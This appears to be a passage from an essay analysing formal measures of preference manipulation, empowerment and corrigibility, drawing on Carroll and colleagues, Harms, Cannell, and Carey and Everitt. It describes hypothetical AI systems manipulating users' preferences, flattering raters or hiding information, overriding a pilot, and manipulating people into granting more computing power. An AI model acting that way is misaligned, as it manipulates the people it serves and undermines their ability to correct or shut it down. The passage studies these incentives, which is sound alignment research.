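| The goals she would have had without the influence | 0.5, if she would have kept wanting B | 0 | Hold people to the course it predicts for them |

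If the baseline is her present goals, persuading her earns the same score as repairing the kitchen so that B arrives 90% of the time. Talking is usually cheaper than hiring a cook, so a system that maximised this score would mostly persuade people instead of improving their options.

Measured against her original goal, the score falls to 0 because she now orders A and never gets B. This result assumes that her new taste decides what she orders. If the modeller chose her order instead, as when calculating empowerment, the modeller would find that she can still get B half the time and would record no loss.

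The measure also needs to specify when the original goal is recorded. Suppose the modeller records her goals on Monday, and on Tuesday she tries A at a friend's house and decides she prefers it. Nobody has manipulated her, but her score falls to 0, and the system can restore it to 0.5 by talking her out of her new preference.

The average over both goals is (0.9 + 0.5)/2 = 0.7 whatever she wants, so the system has no reason to change her taste or to avoid changing it. It also has no reason to favor the dish she wants. Raising either dish's success rate by ten points adds 0.05 to the score, even if she will never order it. The goal-attainment measure behaves similarly because it also does not depend on which goal she has.

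The fourth baseline depends on a forecast of what she would have wanted without the assistant. If she would have come to want A anyway, her score is 0.9 with or without the assistant. If there was a 30% chance of this, her expected score without the assistant is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.62. With the assistant she always orders A, which she would have wanted only 30% of the time, so her expected score is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. The loss of 0.35 is an estimate that nobody can check, because she did have the assistant.

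### Present goals and original goals

Carroll and colleagues examined this choice for AI systems that try to satisfy people's preferences rather than increase their power. In their model, each cognitive state a person can be in has its own reward function, so the person can rate the same event differently in different states. They call a situation normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have. The dinner is ambiguous in this sense because persuading her is best if she ends up judging by A, but leaving her alone is best if she ends up judging by B.

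They compare eight notions of what an AI system should optimise. The last column below applies each notion to the diner, assuming that she would keep wanting B if left alone and that persuasion takes effect from the next evening.

| Notion | Whose evaluation counts | Would the assistant talk her round to A? |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Hers at each moment | Yes, given enough evenings |
| Final reward | Hers at the end, applied to the whole period | Yes, given enough evenings |
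| Initial reward | Hers at the start | No, and it would talk her back if she changed her own mind |
| Natural shifts reward | What hers would have been at each moment without the system | No |
| Constrained real-time reward | Hers at each moment, but the system may not alter how her preferences develop | No |
| Myopic reward | Hers now, ignoring all later evenings | No |
| Privileged reward | One set of preferences that the designer considers correct | Only if the designer favours A |
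| ParetoUD | Every set of preferences she could come to have | No |

Real-time reward corresponds to the baseline of present goals. In the example of Bob, whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist, the natural Bob rates being shown conspiracy theories at −100 and the converted Bob rates it at +100. A system that maximises real-time reward loses 100 at the first step but is ahead by the third, so for any period longer than two steps, its best policy is to convert Bob and keep showing him conspiracy theories.

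Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for models in which a person's preferences can change once, permanently. If the average reward after the change is higher than the best average available without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always bring about the change. Suppose the assistant earns a fixed reward of 0.9 per evening once the diner is persuaded and 0.5 if she is left alone, and that persuading her spoils one dinner. Over two evenings, leaving her alone earns more, 1.0 against 0.9. Over three, persuading her earns more, 1.8 against 1.5, and the advantage grows with each further evening.

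A shorter planning period doesn't reliably remove the problem. Clickbait gets an immediate click and then makes users trust the recommendations less, so only a system that looks ahead has a reason to avoid it. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one reason YouTube explored longer planning periods.

Final reward gives the system even more freedom, since it counts only the last evaluation. Carroll and colleagues compare it to the usual way of training language models on human feedback, in which people rate answers after reading them. They suggest that this could encourage a model to win over its raters by flattering them or hiding information.

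Judging by initial preferences seems safer, because a system that ignores later preferences gains nothing directly from changing them. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system starts, it will keep him one, and convert him again if he changes his mind. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Updating the system from time to time wouldn't necessarily help, because a person kept in one state may sincerely ask to stay there.

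Serving someone's initial goals can even require changing them. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek has one great ambition, to be a poet, but doesn't pursue it. His AI assistant could motivate him to, but he would dislike life as a poet. A system that served his initial ambition would make him a poet and keep him one, although he would by then rate every step of it at −10. So using a person's original goals as the baseline doesn't always preserve those goals, and it can leave the person worse off by every standard they currently hold.

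### Averaging over goals she might have

In 2024 Max Harms proposed a measure of a principal's power, where the principal is the person whom an AI system is meant to serve. Harms wanted corrigibility to be a system's only goal, and he thought of a corrigible system as one that empowers its principal to correct it. He began with the idea that power is a causal connection from what someone values, through her actions, to what happens. His formula for a situation $x$ is

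$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{power}(x) = {} & \mathbb{E}_{v,v'\sim Q,\; a\sim P(A\mid x,v),\; d\sim P(D\mid x,v',a)}\,[v(d)] \\
& - \mathbb{E}_{v,v'\sim Q,\; a'\sim P(A\mid x,v'),\; d'\sim P(D\mid x,v',a')}\,[v(d')].
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $v$ and $v'$ are two sets of values, drawn independently from a fixed distribution $Q$. Each set assigns a number to every outcome. In the upper line the person acts on $v$, which produces an action $a$ and an outcome $d$. In the lower line she acts on $v'$ instead. Both lines rate the outcome by $v$, so the difference is how much better things turn out, according to $v$, because she acted on $v$ rather than $v'$.

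In the dinner example, let getting the dish she wants be worth 1 and anything else 0, and let $Q$ give each taste an even chance. When she orders what she wants, she gets it 70% of the time on average. When she orders according to an unrelated taste, her order matches what she wants only half the time, so she gets the dish she wants 35% of the time. Her power is 0.70 − 0.35 = 0.35, both before and after the assistant persuades her to want A.

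The outcome in both lines also depends on $v'$ directly, which accounts for people who get what they want without doing anything. Harms imagines a queen, Alice, whose servants bring her meals. She rates pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50, and she orders her favourite 90% of the time. Her power is about 31 if the servants bring what she ordered 70% of the time, and about 57 if they always do. If they ignore her orders and read her favourite from her body language, she eats very well but her power is zero, because her orders make no difference.

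A reader asked whether a system that maximised this measure might manipulate the principal's actions without changing her values, for instance by getting her to order pizza every time because pizza is the easiest thing to provide. Harms replied that her power would then be zero, because if she orders pizza whatever she values, the two lines of the formula are identical and cancel out. The goal-attainment measure also gave a low score to the diner who orders what the assistant names regardless of her taste, so both measures give low scores when the assistant controls what a person does.

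Harms kept $Q$ fixed so that a system maximising the diner's power would have no incentive to make her taste unpredictable. If he had used the real probability $q$ that she wants A, her power would be $1.4\,q(1-q)$. This is about 0.13 when she is 90% likely to want B, and it reaches its maximum of 0.35 when she is equally likely to want either dish.

But Harms saw that removing the incentive to change people's values doesn't create a reason not to change them. A system that could increase someone's power by completely reshaping her values would do so, and he regarded this as a serious flaw.

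### A mistake in the subtraction

In 2025 Harms published a correction to the second line of the formula. He had subtracted this line so that a powerless person would score zero, but a system can also increase the difference by lowering the line's value.

Suppose the kitchen is now perfectly reliable, and that a spoiled dinner is worth −1 to everyone. A kitchen that always serves what the diner orders gives her a power of 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. Another kitchen reads her taste from her face, and serves her order when it contradicts her taste and a spoiled dinner when the two agree. In the upper line of the formula, her order and her taste come from independent draws, so they agree half the time and the average is 0. In the lower line they always agree, so the average is −1. Her power is 0 − (−1) = 1, twice what the first kitchen gives her. In real life people's orders nearly always agree with their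 tastes, so she would get a spoiled dinner nearly every night.

Harms described the same flaw in a system powerful enough to arrange the whole world. Such a system would have a reason to make things as bad as possible for as many kinds of values as possible. He said none of the other researchers who had read his work seemed to have noticed this. The simplest fix is to drop the second line, which leaves the plain average, 0.7 in the dinner example. He worried that a system maximising this average would fall back on the most typical values whenever its instructions were ambiguous, and that it might gather power for itself in the meantime because most values would favour that. He recommended discarding the formalism except as a cautionary tale, though he still thought corrigibility was a promising goal.

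The mistake isn't specific to changing values, and a different formula could avoid it. But it shows that a measure can match intuition in every ordinary example and still reward something terrible when a system maximises it.

### Cannell's case for maximising human options

Jacob Cannell's *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022), an essay on the forum LessWrong, defends a bolder use of averaging. Cannell argues that nearly every long-term goal requires the same things, such as knowledge, wealth, health and influence, so the best long-term plans for different goals become similar. A system that maximised people's future options would therefore serve whatever values they turned out to have, without needing a detailed model of those values. Cannell also thinks such a model would go out of date, because people's values drift and errors in predicting them compound.

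Cannell considers whether such a system would try to change people's minds. He thinks that early on it would probably do better to improve itself than to improve people. Later, human minds might limit human options, and the system would then try to change some aspects of those minds. He expects such changes to be in people's long-term interest, because power helps with almost any goal.

Readers raised several objections. One reader couldn't see how the formula would distinguish between two ways a system could spend a Monday. It could gather resources and hand them to a person on Tuesday, which would be good for her. Or it could brainwash her into being more power-hungry, so that she gathered more resources herself from Tuesday onwards. Cannell replied that a system more capable than people would find it more effective to create the wealth directly.

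That may often be true, but it makes the person's safety from brainwashing depend on what happens to be easier. The example also shows that averaging makes a system indifferent to whether a person wants A or B, but not to every change in the person. The system still favours traits that help with almost any goal, such as thrift and ambition, over traits that use up resources, such as generosity or a love of long holidays. The same reader observed that the values that differ most from power-seeking are also the ones that determine what people would do with power.

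Another objection was that people often want to give up options. They take submarine trips, tie themselves to trees in protest, and spend money on dinner. One reader pointed out that in the study by Du and colleagues, the assistant for the simulated moon lander tended to override the pilot and hover when the designers gave the empowerment term too much weight. It hovered because landing reduces the number of places the craft can go next. Cannell thought the game was too short to be a fair test, since in a longer one the craft would run out of fuel. He agreed that options are a good guide only to what people want in the long term, and he proposed learning their short-term preferences directly.

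A reader also asked what the system would do if, after centuries of a good life, she decided that she no longer wanted to live. Cannell answered that a system maximising only her options would never want her to give up, and that any well-aligned system would prevent suicide, partly because most people in that state would choose relief from their suffering if they could. He judges the person by goals other than the ones she has at the time, so he too relies on a baseline, though not an average over all goals.

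### When the taste itself counts as an outcome

So far the goals in the average have been only about dishes. If the state also includes her taste, a system that maximises her options has a strong reason to make her easier to change.

In the unreliable kitchen, her empowerment over the dish is about 0.81 bits, counting no dinner as a third outcome. Repairing the kitchen completely would bring it to 1 bit, a gain of 0.19. Making her taste malleable would add a full bit, as long as she controls the change. The system would therefore gain about five times as much by making her taste malleable as by fixing the kitchen.

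POWER has the same tendency when its goals range over pairs of dish and taste. In the original dinner example, POWER rose from 2/3 to 4/5 when a firm person became malleable and the assistant stayed silent.

Some people would welcome this, such as someone who wants to stop craving cigarettes. But a system that pursued the score would treat every settled conviction as a missing option. It could raise the score by loosening a woman's religious faith or her love for her husband, since a person who can hold or drop either at will can reach more final states than one who can't. It would gain nothing by then choosing her beliefs for her, and might reduce her measured power. This danger is less familiar than propaganda, because the system wouldn't be trying to make people want anything in particular.

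### What she would have wanted anyway

Harms tried to prevent the reshaping of values by adding a term for it. He first computes how much an AI system's policy $\pi$ raises the principal's expected power, compared with a policy $\pi_0$ of doing nothing. (He calls this gain empowerment, but he doesn't mean channel capacity.) He then multiplies it by the similarity between the values she is likely to have under each policy:

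$$\text{corrigibility}(\pi) = \text{gain in power}(\pi) \times \text{sim}\big(P(V\mid\pi),\, P(V\mid\pi_0)\big).$$

The similarity is 1 if the two distributions are identical and 0 if they don't overlap. Harms multiplied the terms because he saw no way to say how much change in values a given gain in power would justify. With a product, a system needs both terms to be high to score well.

He suggests $e^{-D}$ as one similarity function, where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Suppose the diner would be 90% likely to want B if the system did nothing, but its persuasion makes her 90% likely to want A. Then $D$ is about 1.76 and the similarity is about 0.17, so the system loses more than four-fifths of its score.

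The penalty doesn't depend on how the change came about. Even if the diner asks for a conversation about food that leaves her evenly divided between the dishes, the similarity is about 0.60. Harms noted this when he introduced the term, giving the example of a system that avoids discussing the history of philosophy because that might change someone's values.

A reader objected that the term also stops the system from defending people. Suppose a propagandist would have made the diner 90% likely to want A, but the system protects her, so she remains 90% likely to want B. The similarity is again 0.17. The system therefore gets the same penalty for protecting her as for manipulating her, even if she asked for protection. Harms agreed, and added that the system couldn't even let her defend herself with tools it had provided. In the extreme, he said, it might manipulate her on behalf of whoever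 would otherwise have done it.

Harms called his version "obviously inadequate". He suggested comparing her values with what they would be if the system did nothing only for the present moment. Her values would hardly change if the system froze for a minute, so it could build her a fortress when she asked for one. This helps with defence, but it seems to weaken the protection against gradual influence. The divergence shrinks roughly with the square of the change, so a shift spread evenly over a hundred comparisons would produce about a hundredth of the total divergence of the same shift made at once.

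It is also hard to say what would happen if a system did nothing. Harms pointed out that people would probably switch it off and build another. If the new system changed their values, the original would have a reason to change them in the same way, to match what would have happened had it done nothing. Carroll and colleagues also acknowledge that a policy of inaction is difficult to define in practice. If an assistant has given someone advice every day for years, stopping suddenly would be a large intervention.

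The reader had expected corrigibility to avoid the need to understand human values, and was disappointed that it depended on an undefined idea of manipulation. Harms conceded that a system using his formula would need at least a rough understanding of people's values to avoid disturbing them. He still thought this was easier than specifying those values in advance.

Another reader proposed giving each instruction a budget of influence, so that a request to learn philosophy would permit about as much change as philosophy lessons usually cause. Harms found this promising but worried that if a propagandist rewarded AI systems for changing people's minds, a system could use up its budget earning that reward. The reader answered that the kind of influence should also be typical of the task. This proposal moves partway from fixing her goals to judging how they change.

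Carroll and colleagues find related weaknesses in natural shifts reward and constrained real-time reward, which both depend on how someone's preferences would develop if the system did nothing. Natural shifts reward avoids locking people in, but it can still lead to unwanted influence, because Derek's natural self also wants him to become a poet. Constrained real-time reward prevents influence by forbidding any departure from the natural course. But it leaves inaction as the only acceptable policy in most of their examples, and it rules out teaching and therapy, whose whole purpose may be to change the person.

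### Requiring every goal to agree

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, considers every reward function the person could come to have instead of choosing a single baseline. It permits a policy only if the policy does at least as well as inaction under each of them. They call such policies unambiguously desirable (UD). Among these, ParetoUD selects one that can't do better under one reward function without doing worse under another.

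Persuading the diner to want A fails this test. It raises her score from 0 to 0.9 judged by a taste for A, but lowers it from 0.5 to 0 judged by a taste for B. Repairing the kitchen so that B arrives 90% of the time passes, because it raises her score by B to 0.9 and leaves her score by A at 0, since she still orders B. The test therefore distinguishes helping her get what she wants from changing her wants to fit what is available, which a baseline of present goals does not.

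The drawback is that a single dissenting preference can block a change. In Bob's case, only inaction passes. A course that helps someone give up gambling might also fail if her gambling self would prefer to be left alone. Carroll and colleagues accept that designers will have to choose between systems that do too little and systems that depend on contested judgements about which influences are legitimate. They also note that their model can't directly express a preference about one's own preferences, such as the wish to stop wanting to gamble. That seems a significant omission, since such a wish is often the best evidence that someone would welcome a change.

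Later work pays more attention to how preferences form. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that systems aligned strongly to people's past preferences will fit less and less well as culture changes, a form of lock-in across a whole society. It quotes Kanwal and Tran, who argued earlier in 2026 that alignment research should focus on regulating AI systems' influence on how preferences develop. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people construct their preferences through interaction rather than merely revealing them. On that view, user satisfaction is poor evidence that a system is good, since the system may have shaped what users want. These arguments make any fixed list of goals look less suitable as a baseline. But someone would then have to say which ways of forming a preference are acceptable, and John Christman's test for whether a desire is a person's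 own showed how hard that is.

Non-obstruction also considers many goals at once. Turner suggested in 2020 that people want corrigible AI systems because such systems wouldn't get in their way if they changed their minds. Carey and Everitt formally define this for one decision, whether an AI system shuts down. Their definition uses a list of goals that a person might have had and how she would behave under each one. The system is non-obstructive if, for every goal on the list, she does at least as well with the system as she would if it shut down.

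Their example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking. Suppose it manipulates the user and then does the opposite of what she asks, but it has worked out whether the conversation is good for her, so it shuts down exactly when it should. By her actual values, this does no harm. But if she had simply wanted the chatbot to obey her, the result would be worth −1 to her, compared with 0 if it had shut down. The chatbot is therefore obstructive, even though it serves her actual goals.

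Carey and Everitt prove that a system is non-obstructive in this sense exactly when it meets two conditions. It must shut down whenever the person asks, and it must ensure that she is vigilant, meaning that she asks whenever letting it continue would be worse for her than shutting it down. The result covers only changes of goal that leave her as vigilant as before.

If we extend the definition to the dinner example, it is stricter than averaging over goals. Suppose the assistant rearranges the kitchen so that A always arrives and B arrives 45% of the time. The average rises from 0.7 to 0.725, but the assistant now counts as obstructive because someone who wants B would do better without it. The definition still allows the assistant to persuade the diner to want A. The test assumes each goal in turn and that she acts on it, and for every goal the kitchen is as reliable as it would be without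 the assistant, so the test doesn't detect the persuasion.

Carey and Everitt recognise a gap of this kind in their own account. A system that meets their conditions could still influence someone's mood, her preferences, or her instructions about anything other than shutdown, provided it did enough good to compensate. They suggest it might cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. They also point out that vigilance depends on the person's true utility function, and that a designer who knew this function could have the system maximise it. If the person's goals can change, the designer would first have to decide which of her utility functions is the true one.
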